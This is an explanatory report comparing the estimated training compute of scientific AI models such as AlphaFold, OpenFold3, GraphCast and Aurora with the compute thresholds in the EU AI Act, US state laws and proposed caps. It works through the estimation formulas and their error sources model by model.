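# How much computing power scientific AI models are trained with, compared with proposed limits on AI training

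## How training compute is counted and where the limits have been set

Training an AI model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Since 2023, governments have used this total to single out AI models for oversight, reasoning that the most capable general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have also needed the most computation to train. The thresholds in laws, drafts and treaty proposals range from 10^22 operations (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) to 10^26.

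Scientists also train AI models. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, GraphCast forecasts the weather, ESM3 generates new proteins and Evo 2 models DNA. A limit based only on training compute would apply to these models just as it would to a chatbot. Whether it would hinder scientific AI therefore depends on each model's measured training compute, which depends partly on how people count it.

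Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these steps it can perform in a second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, the chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. It would need about ten years to reach 10^23 FLOP and about ten thousand years to reach 10^26, so developers link thousands of chips together. No chip sustains its peak speed, because it spends time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that a training run achieves is called its utilisation and is often 30 to 50 per cent.

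### Two ways to estimate a training run

Developers can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware they used. The European Commission accepts either method in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

The design method needs two numbers. One is the count of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The other is the count of tokens, the units of training data: a piece of a word for a language model, an amino acid for a protein model, a DNA letter for a genomic model. The formula is:

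training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass starts from the error in the prediction. It calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, to adjust that parameter, and how much each incoming number contributed, to carry the error back to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass adds four operations.

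The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

For a hypothetical language model with 5 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, the design method gives 6 × (5 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^22 FLOP. If the developer trained it on 1,000 A100 chips for eight days (691,200 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, the hardware method gives 1,000 × 691,200 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4, or about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The two results differ by about 4 per cent.

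Agreement this close depends on knowing the utilisation, which an outsider often has to guess. The same chips running for the same eight days come to 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 1.1 × 10^23 at 50 per cent, and the higher figure is above one of the European Union's limits. The Commission asks developers for an estimate within 30 per cent. Estimates based on a chip count and a rough training time in a published paper will often be less accurate. The error matters little on a scale that spans four powers of ten, unless the model is close to a limit.

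The Commission's worked examples show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another with only 600 million parameters comes to more, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. The Commission also counts repeated data every time the model trains on it. One developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens. This rule matters for science, where good data can be scarce and researchers may train on the same examples many times.

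The design formula works only for standard transformers. A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models; it compares each token with the other tokens in the passage. The Commission restricts the formula to some large, "dense" language models of this type, dense meaning that every parameter acts on every token. Plenty of models break that assumption:

- A weather model has no obvious tokens, and it may apply the same parameters at thousands of points on a map.
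- A model of molecules may do most of its work on pairs of tokens, so that doubling the length of the input quadruples the work or worse.
- Some designs run the data through the same layers several times before producing an answer, and the formula then gives too low a figure.
- "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then gives too high a figure.

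The formula also undercounts the work when inputs are long, because it omits the operations that compare tokens with one another, which involve no parameters. According to a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites, the ratio of missing work to counted work is roughly the input length divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). For a model 2,048 values wide that takes in 4,096 tokens at once, the missing work is about a sixth of the counted work. If the same model took in a million DNA letters at once, the missing work would be about forty times the counted work. The Commission's own condition for using the formula is based on total parameters rather than width, and practically any model would meet it.

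For an unusual design, a developer can still count the operations in one full pass, forward and backward, and multiply by the number of passes. Outsiders rarely have enough detail to do this, so they usually use the hardware method. Their figure can then be no more accurate than the paper's account of the chips used, the days of training and the numerical precision.

### What goes into the total

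Developers usually run small experiments first, then one large pre-training run that builds the model's general abilities, then further rounds of fine-tuning on narrower data. The Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters when it decides whether a model is general-purpose. To decide whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, it counts the cumulative computation behind the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples produced by another model).

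A developer that generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation used to generate all 100. Computation for publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data. The total also excludes safety tests, evaluations, and failed experiments whose only use was to inform the engineers. The exclusion for distillation, in which a large "parent" model is used to teach a smaller one, looks the most generous, because the parent's own training need not count towards the smaller model's total.

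A developer who starts from an existing model's parameters has to add the computation used to produce them, so even a brief round of scientific training on top of a very large language model has a total that includes the large model's training. Different rules apply when the developer modifies another company's model.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent (14 per cent in the largest typical case they knew of), and many different companies fine-tune the same model, which makes a running total impractical. The second reason is weaker now, because developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training since the two wrote in 2024. Heim and Koessler also report estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance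 as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, which is a reason to monitor that stage even where it uses a small share of the compute.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision (the number of bits a chip uses to store each number). Chips work faster at lower precision, but a developer cannot reduce its legal total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Precision does matter in the hardware method, because the peak speed in the formula has to match the precision of the run. Entering a chip's 16-bit speed for a run in 32-bit arithmetic can make the result several times too high.

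### Where the laws draw their lines

A cap forbids training above a certain amount of compute, while a reporting threshold allows it but imposes duties on the developer. The general limits in American and European law are all thresholds or presumptions, not caps. A draft treaty would set a cap at 10^24 FLOP. The highest threshold, 10^26 FLOP, entered American policy with the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

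| Level (operations) | Law | Effect above the level | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | US executive order, 2023 | Duty to report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 10^26 | California, SB 53 | Duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| 10^26 | New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
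| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | Indication that a model is general-purpose, with basic duties | Non-binding guidance since July 2025 |

The executive order required companies to tell the government about training runs they had under way or planned, how they protected the trained model's parameters from theft, and what they found when they tested a model for dangerous abilities. The threshold of 10^26 operations applied until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. It covered "any model" above that amount, whatever its purpose, but the order set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Integer operations counted as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not have avoided the requirement by changing the type of arithmetic.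 Owners of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second also had to report it. A cluster running at exactly that speed would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full utilisation.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The 10^26 threshold remains in state law, and California places its heaviest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue condition alone would exempt a university laboratory from these requirements, however large its model.

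The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which places it in the systemic-risk category. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies allocate chips well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run begins. Developers of models in this category must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

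A developer can contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of proving that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Citing safeguards does not help, because in the Commission's view a model still carries the risks that its safeguards address.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the fines go up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. Restricting access is the closest this group of laws comes to a prohibition, but it limits a model's availability in Europe and does not outlaw training it. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*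 reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, had begun its first enforcement actions by late November.

The 10^25 threshold may change. Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu) directs the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

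The Commission uses a threshold below the systemic-risk one, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide which models are general-purpose. Developers of such models have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It raised the figure tenfold after concluding that the smaller models among its reference examples came from academic groups and research non-profits and did not represent the models the law should cover.

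Besides meeting the compute threshold, a model must be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both criteria is still excluded if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission gives an example that covers much of physical science, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically for weather patterns or physical systems, and classifies it as not general-purpose. None of the examples is a protein or DNA model. Such models generate strings of letters, which arguably count as text, but there would be a strong case that a model limited to biology is too narrow to qualify.

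EU law would leave alone a weather model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP because of its purpose, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP with no exemptions would forbid it. To allow scientific models, a cap has to exempt them or be set above the compute they use.

### The largest general-purpose runs

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that in 2023 the largest training run in the main public database was Gemini Ultra's, from Google, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. By April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90 per cent intervals).

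The compute used to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold a year. If that growth continued for three years after Gemini Ultra, the largest training run of late 2026 would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. This projection could easily be several times too high or too low, because most companies do not disclose their totals and outsiders have to estimate them. Even so, the largest general-purpose training runs are probably well above every limit in the table.

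### Why regulators chose compute, and the main objection

Regulators want to know which models might be dangerous before anyone releases them, but most of the obvious measures, such as a model's abilities or its number of users, are available only after training. A company can estimate training compute cheaply in advance, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors. Heim and Koessler add that cutting compute to stay under a threshold will generally make the model weaker, and that compute tracks cost, which keeps the regulatory burden on well-funded companies.

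The main objection is that the link between compute and capability weakens as methods improve. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that later models will do more with less compute and so fall below a fixed threshold. They cite image-recognition models whose accuracy rose from 81.8 to 84.4 per cent in under a year while computation fell by 42 per cent, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations. An A100 at full speed performs 17.6 billion operations in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so these figures must describe processing a single image rather than a training run, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks. Still, the direction of the trend is not seriously disputed. Heim and Koessler accept it, but reply that the change is gradual and that regulators can revise the threshold.

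Gupta and colleagues make a stronger case about specialised models. In one comparison, a model with 170 million parameters outlined objects in photographs more accurately than a general model with 3 billion (81.7 against 73.4 on a standard score). Because a specialised model can lead its field at a modest size, a compute limit would probably leave much of science unaffected, but it could also miss a small model specialised in something dangerous.

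Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and they advise against letting it alone determine which restrictions ultimately apply. A cap goes against this advice because it stops even a harmless model from being trained if it exceeds the limit, whereas a reporting threshold would only require the developer to file some paperwork. This problem grows as training becomes more efficient, because a government that wanted to hold general-purpose AI at a fixed level of ability would have to keep lowering the cap towards the amounts of compute used to train scientific models.

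## AlphaFold and protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen from the amino-acid sequence. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that the model's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms in a blind test, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

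AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model is far more accurate than standard docking software, which chemists use to work out how a drug fits into a protein.

AlphaFold 2 has only 93 million parameters (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022, *FastFold*), and AlphaFold 3 has only about 500 million (La, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *MegaFold*). Both still take far more computation to train than language models of the same size.

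### Why the parameter formula fails

AlphaFold 2 starts by looking up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The model stores this evidence in a grid, with a row for each related sequence and a column for each amino acid. A second grid, the pair representation, has a cell for every pair of amino acids. A chain of 256 amino acids has 65,536 such cells, so a parameter that acts on pairs is used 65,536 times in one pass, where the formula assumes 256. Some steps work on three amino acids at a time, because the distances between three points have to form a possible triangle. The computation in those steps grows with the cube of the chain's length, so a chain twice as long needs eight times as much.

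The model then feeds its answer back in and runs again, which DeepMind calls recycling. During training, the number of passes is chosen at random, from one to four.

AlphaFold 3 keeps the pair representation but produces the final structure by diffusion. Training adds random noise to the known positions of the atoms, and the model learns to remove that noise. For each pass through the main network, the diffusion part trains on 48 noisy copies of the same structure, and the formula doesn't count this repetition either.

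By a crude count, the formula underestimates the computation used to train AlphaFold 2 by a factor of about 400. DeepMind trained the model on about 10 million fragments of 256 amino acids, then on about 1.5 million fragments of 384, for a total of 3.1 billion amino acids. If each amino acid is a token, the formula gives 6 × (9.3 × 10^7) × (3.1 × 10^9), or about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. If each pair of amino acids in a fragment is a token, the result is 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and recycling adds roughly half as much again, for a total of about 7 × 10^20. The count is crude because many of the parameters act on the other grid.

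### AlphaFold 2 from its hardware

Jumper and colleagues trained the model for about a week on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3, an AI chip, and then fine-tuned it for about four days. Each chip has two cores and a peak speed of 123 trillion FLOP/s, so each core peaks at 61.5 trillion FLOP/s. The total of about eleven days is roughly 950,400 seconds.

128 × (6.15 × 10^13) × 950,400 = 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP at peak speed

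At 40 per cent utilisation the total is 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP, about 3,300 times below 10^25 and 33,000 times below 10^26. Some later papers give the hardware as "128 TPUv3" without mentioning cores, and reading this as 128 whole chips doubles the figure.

The assumed 40 per cent is probably too high. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the training software and measured its speed on 512 A100 chips during the fine-tuning stage. The chips ran at a combined 6.02 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 12 trillion FLOP/s each, which is under 4 per cent of peak. They projected that the whole training would take 20,738 chip-hours. At the same speed throughout, that would be about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, which is close to the crude count from pairs and less than a third of the conventional estimate.

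Utilisation is so low because matrix multiplication, the operation AI chips do fastest, accounted for only 14.7 per cent of the original software's running time on an A100. The chip spent most of the rest on small operations such as averaging and rescaling, which take time but add few FLOP.

The same problem distorts estimates from newer hardware. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation for the 20,738 A100 hours gives 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. *ScaleFold* (2024) repeated the first stage of AlphaFold 2's training in under ten hours on up to 2,080 H100s, a later Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the same assumption gives up to 3 × 10^22. Estimates for essentially the same job differ by a factor of ten because faster chips sit idle more of the time. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* treats an estimate as accurate to within a factor of three when only utilisation is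 guessed. That margin is too narrow for AlphaFold models, though the error is usually an overestimate.

### AlphaFold 3 and the open models

AlphaFold 3 is usually said to have been trained on 256 A100 chips for about 20 days (1.73 million seconds). These figures are less firm than those for AlphaFold 2, because the AlphaFold 3 article doesn't give the hardware or duration in its description of training. A survey table in *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics* (2025) confirms the type of chip but not the number of chips or days.

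256 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 1,728,000 = 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP at peak speed

At 30 per cent utilisation, this comes to 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/240 of 10^25 FLOP and 1/2,400 of 10^26 FLOP. Even 30 per cent looks high, because when La and colleagues profiled an open version of AlphaFold 3, preparing the data took 38 per cent of each training step on average, and the chips often stood idle until the data was ready. If AlphaFold 3 was trained at the 4 per cent utilisation measured for AlphaFold 2, the total would be about 5 × 10^21 FLOP.

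The best check on these numbers is OpenFold3-preview2, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3 by a group of universities, companies and national laboratories. The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* gives 155,000 training steps on 256 H100s. Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026), in *STORM*, report that training took 14 days, or 86,016 chip-hours. That is plausible given the timings in *TurboPairFormer* (2026), which tested faster software for this type of model. At those speeds the same steps would take about 11 days of pure computation, and OpenFold3's own software was slower. Fourteen days of training would use 9.2 × 10^22 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation, or 1.2 × 10^23 at 40 per cent. The higher figure is just above the European Commission's 10^23 threshold, which does not apply to narrow models.

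RoseTTAFold, the University of Washington's rival to AlphaFold 2, was smaller. The survey lists about 28 days of training on V100s, an older Nvidia chip, but not how many were used. Eight V100s running at peak speed for that long would perform 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 3.0 × 10^20 in 32-bit, and the real total would be lower in either case. For the model's successor, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, the survey lists about eight days on eight A6000 chips.

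| Model | Chips and time | Assumed utilisation | Estimate (FLOP) | Factor below 10^25 | Factor below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold All-Atom | 8 A6000s, 8 days | 30% | 2.6 × 10^20 | 39,000 | 390,000 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 128 TPU v3 cores, 11 days | 40% | 3.0 × 10^21 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 256 A100s, about 20 days | 30% | 4.1 × 10^22 | 240 | 2,400 |
| OpenFold3-preview2 | 256 H100s, 14 days | 30% | 9.2 × 10^22 | 110 | 1,100 |

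These margins remain large whatever utilisation is assumed. Even if the chips training OpenFold3-preview2 had run at full speed for the whole two weeks, they would have performed 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 33 times less than 10^25.

Boltz-2, a widely used open model that also predicts how tightly a drug binds to a protein, is missing from the table because its developers have not published enough detail. Pandit and colleagues offer an estimate but call it "very rough". It also assumes that an H100 runs at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, which is twice the chip's ordinary peak and applies only when it can skip zeros in the data. Some of this work may need little computation. Pandit and colleagues' own model, STORM, has about 20 million parameters and ignores protein structure, yet it matched or beat Boltz-2 at predicting binding strength on several tests. They say its training was more than 100,000 times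 faster.

Models that design new proteins use a similar amount of training compute. According to *Emyx* (2026), training RFdiffusion3 took about 2,688 H200 GPU-hours, or roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation, and training Emyx took about a quarter of that.

### Why these models stayed small

DeepMind could have afforded much larger training runs, but the main constraint is the supply of experimental structures. Jumper and colleagues counted about 100,000 unique proteins with known structures in 2021. NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for OpenFold3 lists about 400,000 experimental structures in the training data. The second number is higher partly because laboratories often determine the structure of the same protein several times, for example with different molecules attached.

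If each structure had 500 amino acids, 400,000 structures would contain 200 million amino acids. One of the small language models in the Commission's examples was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 180,000 times that number.

The supply of structures grows slowly. Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 8,856 structures, nearly all those added to the public archive over about eight and a half months, apart from the very largest complexes. At that rate, the archive gains roughly 12,600 structures a year, equal to about 3 per cent of the number in OpenFold3's training set.

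Training longer on the same structures cannot make up for this. During AlphaFold 3's development, some of its abilities peaked early and then declined, most likely because the model had begun to memorise its few examples. The developers changed how often they trained it on each type of data and stopped training when its overall score was best. The OpenFold3 team also ended each training stage once the model's score had peaked. A laboratory with a hundred times as many chips would have gained little from them without more data or a different model design.

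Memory is a lesser constraint than the shortage of protein structures to train on, which software can't fix. La and colleagues found that the open version of AlphaFold 3 ran out of memory on sequences longer than 590 amino acids, while a language model of similar size could handle thousands of tokens on the same chip. Better software has since eased the memory limit.

Developers can partly get around the shortage by training on predicted structures. DeepMind used an early version of AlphaFold 2 to predict structures for 355,993 sequences, then drew three-quarters of the final model's training examples from these predictions. This made the final model considerably more accurate. OpenFold3-preview2 used about 13 million predicted protein structures. But predictions are much less useful than the same number of measurements, because the model that made them learned from the same experiments and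 its mistakes can carry over to the new model.

Far more protein sequences are available without structures than with them. One database that DeepMind helped to build covers 2.2 billion of them. Structure predictors built on protein language models, such as ESMFold2, can use these sequences, but the computing power used to train the language model then counts towards the predictor's total.

### What the published figures leave out

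The eleven-day figure for AlphaFold 2 covers one training run. DeepMind first trained a model to make predictions that were used as training data, then trained five final models with different random starting points. If all six runs took the same computation, the total would be about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/500 of 10^25 FLOP. A cap would normally apply to each model separately, so the other four final models would not count toward its total. Under the Commission's method, the computation used to make the predictions would count as synthetic data generation, but the first model's training might be excluded because it is a "parent" model.

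The predictions could account for a large part of OpenFold3-preview2's total compute. The team made 26 million predictions, two for each of 13 million structures, and kept the better of each pair. AlphaFold 2 takes about a minute on a V100 to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids. At that rate, the predictions would have taken about 430,000 V100 hours. If utilisation was the same as in training, this would add nearly two-thirds to the training total, bringing it to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The real figure is probably lower, since newer software is faster and many of the proteins are likely to be shorter. The team has published the predictions, so another developer who trained on them could leave this compute out of its total under the Commission's exemption for public data.

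Nobody outside these laboratories knows how much computation went into trial runs. Abramson and colleagues mention at least two extra versions of AlphaFold 3, one trained on older data for a fair test and another fine-tuned to use information about where a drug binds. Dozens of smaller experiments probably came before them. But DeepMind would have needed the equivalent of about 240 full training runs to reach 10^25 FLOP.

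Training totals also leave out the computation used to run a model. AlphaFold 3's predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets kept improving as the developers raised the number of attempts per target from five to 1,000 and picked the one the model scored highest. A cap on training would therefore not stop a laboratory from getting better results on some problems by running the same model more times.

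The largest gap in public information concerns commercial models. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that developed AlphaFold 3 with DeepMind, has since built IsoDDE. Pandit and colleagues note that IsoDDE has the highest reported scores on several tests of binding strength, but that the company has not disclosed what its training data contains. The company does not appear to have published a compute figure either. A company can pay for private experiments or generate training data by simulation, so it is less limited by the public supply of structures. IsoDDE would need about 240 times the estimated compute of AlphaFold 3 to reach 10^25 FLOP. Training at that scale seems unlikely for a structure predictor, but no public evidence rules it out.

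## GraphCast and materials models, which learn from physical simulations

A shortage of laboratory measurements kept AlphaFold small. AI models of weather and materials depend less on experiments, because much of their training data comes from conventional physics simulations, which can produce more examples with more computing time.

Weather agencies forecast by solving the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, learns from past weather instead. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1959 that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced. The centre combined old observations with a 2016 version of its forecasting program, which filled in the places and times nobody had measured.

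Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) report that GraphCast beat ECMWF's best single forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip. ECMWF's program takes about an hour on a cluster of 11,664 processor cores, though it works at a finer resolution.

### GraphCast's training compute

GraphCast is a graph neural network, which passes information along connections between points. It starts with two snapshots of the weather, six hours apart, on a grid of 1,038,240 points. It gathers this data onto a coarser mesh of 40,962 points, spread almost evenly over the globe. The mesh points then exchange information in 16 rounds. Their connections range from links between close neighbours to links thousands of kilometres long, so distant regions can affect each other within a few rounds. The model then transfers the result back to the grid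 and predicts how 227 quantities at each point, such as temperature and wind at different heights, will change over the next six hours. Running 40 of these steps, each starting from the latest predictions, gives a ten-day forecast.

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips, each with a peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s.

32 × (2.75 × 10^14) × 2,419,200 = 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP at peak speed

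At 30 per cent utilisation the total is 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1,600 times below 10^25.

The parameter formula is a poor check because its result depends on what counts as a token. For GraphCast's 36.7 million parameters, it gives 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP if each grid point counts as a token and 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP if each mesh point does.

Lam and colleagues describe the design in enough detail to count the operations. Each of the 16 rounds applies about 1.05 million parameters to each of the mesh's 327,660 connections, and about 0.79 million to each mesh point. At two operations per parameter, the rounds take about 12 trillion operations. Preparing the data and moving it between the grid and the mesh takes another 17 trillion, because millions of connections link the two. The total is 29 trillion operations for one forward pass, or about 88 trillion with the backward pass included.

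GraphCast's training consisted of 300,000 updates on single six-hour forecasts, then 11,000 on chains of two to twelve forecasts. Together these are equivalent to 377,000 single-forecast updates. Each update used 32 examples.

(8.8 × 10^13) × 32 × 377,000 = 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP

If this count is right, the chips ran at about 5 per cent of their peak speed, close to the 4 per cent for AlphaFold 2. The count excludes the work of recalculating some intermediate results to save memory, but this would add at most about a third. The conventional estimate is therefore probably several times too high.

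### GenCast, Aurora and later weather models

GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, generates many forecasts so that users can judge how likely each outcome is. According to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), it was the first machine-learning model to clearly outperform ECMWF's own set of forecasts at high resolution. It took less time to train than GraphCast. *GenCast* (2023) reports that training took a little over three and a half days on 32 "TPUv5 instances", then just under a day and a half more on the same hardware.

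Google has two versions of this chip, with peak speeds of 197 and 459 trillion FLOP/s, and the developers don't specify which they used. Five days at 30 per cent utilisation comes to 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP if each instance was one of the faster chips, or 8 × 10^20 FLOP if each was one of the slower chips.

Training GenCast mostly on low-resolution data reduced the computing power it needed. The first two million updates used a grid with about one-sixteenth as many points as the full grid, which was used for the last 64,000. Those last updates were 3 per cent of the total but took almost a third of the training time.

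Microsoft's Aurora is much larger, with about 1.25 billion parameters. It predicts weather, and its developers have also adapted it to predict air pollution, ocean waves and hurricanes. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) reports that the main training run took about two and a half weeks on 32 A100 chips. That comes to 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation.

*Geospatial Diffusion-based Evolution Synthesis (GeoDES) for Storm-Centered Weather Augmentation* (2026) separately estimates that one forward pass of Aurora takes about 651 trillion operations. Aurora trained on about 4.8 million examples. If each took three times as many operations as a forward pass, the total is 9.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching that total would have required 62 per cent utilisation of the training hardware, which is suspiciously high. The true total is probably lower, because the estimate assumes that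 every parameter acts on every patch of the map, whereas Aurora does part of its work on a coarser version.

Aurora's developers also list the training times of two competing models. Pangu-Weather took about seven weeks to train on 64 chips, and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, took about one week on the same number. Even if Pangu-Weather's chips had all been A100s running at full speed, they would have performed only 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

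Research groups can do useful work with far less computing power. For *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026), researchers trained small versions of Aurora from scratch on eight GH200 chips, in 13 to 22 hours each. The longest run would have used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming 30 per cent utilisation. Training times differed because of the speed of reading data, so the hardware method would count some of the time spent waiting for data as computation.

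Some of the newest work starts from an existing model. *Xaurora* (2026) describes Aurora as competitive with the best operational systems and adapts it to generate many possible forecasts. Under the Commission's method, Xaurora's total would include Aurora's training compute, which adds less than 10^22 FLOP.

The computing power used to train Google's FGN, which its developers tested against GenCast in 2025, is harder to estimate. Any figure would be a guess without the number of chips used and the training time. FGN's release date and accuracy don't show how much computing power it needed either, since GenCast improved on earlier models but took less computing power to train than GraphCast.

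The Commission's hypothetical weather model, trained with 10^24 FLOP, would have used over a hundred times as much compute as GraphCast, GenCast or Aurora.

### ORBIT and the speed of supercomputers

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States has shown that much larger training runs are technically possible. *ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a climate model with up to 113 billion parameters, which ran at between 6.84 × 10^17 and 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s in tests on the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer. Its successor, which turns coarse climate maps into detailed ones, reached 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s with up to 10 billion parameters, according to *ORBIT-2* (2025).

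These figures are easy to mistake for training totals, partly because "exaFLOPS" (10^18 operations per second) looks so much like a quantity of FLOP. They are speeds, measured in tests of how well the software scales across many chips. Without knowing how long a full training run lasted at what speed, nobody can work out either model's total. The durations needed to reach each limit are simple to calculate, however:

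| Total compute | Time at 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 17 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 72 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 years |

An hour at this speed would be about 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly five times the direct count for GraphCast's entire training. A government laboratory could train a climate model past a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about a week, if it had a reason to. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would be much harder, because many projects share research supercomputers.

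Wang and colleagues used 49,152 "GPUs" in these tests, but Frontier has only 37,888 AMD processors, according to *Boosting Earth System Model Outputs And Saving PetaBytes in their Storage* (2024). Each processor consists of two dies, so the larger number must be a count of dies. Anyone who multiplied it by the peak speed of a whole processor would overestimate the computing power by a factor of two, as with AlphaFold 2's TPU cores.

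### The length of the weather record

GraphCast's training data covered 39 years, from 1979 to 2017, with a snapshot every six hours, for a total of only about 57,000 snapshots. Training drew about 10 million starting points from them, using each one roughly 175 times. Every snapshot contains 236 million numbers, but consecutive snapshots are similar, so the record contains far less independent information than its size suggests.

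Each passing year adds about 1,460 snapshots, or 2.6 per cent. Lam and colleagues found little benefit from adding the years 1959 to 1978. Adding recent years improved the forecasts, perhaps because the model could learn newer weather patterns.

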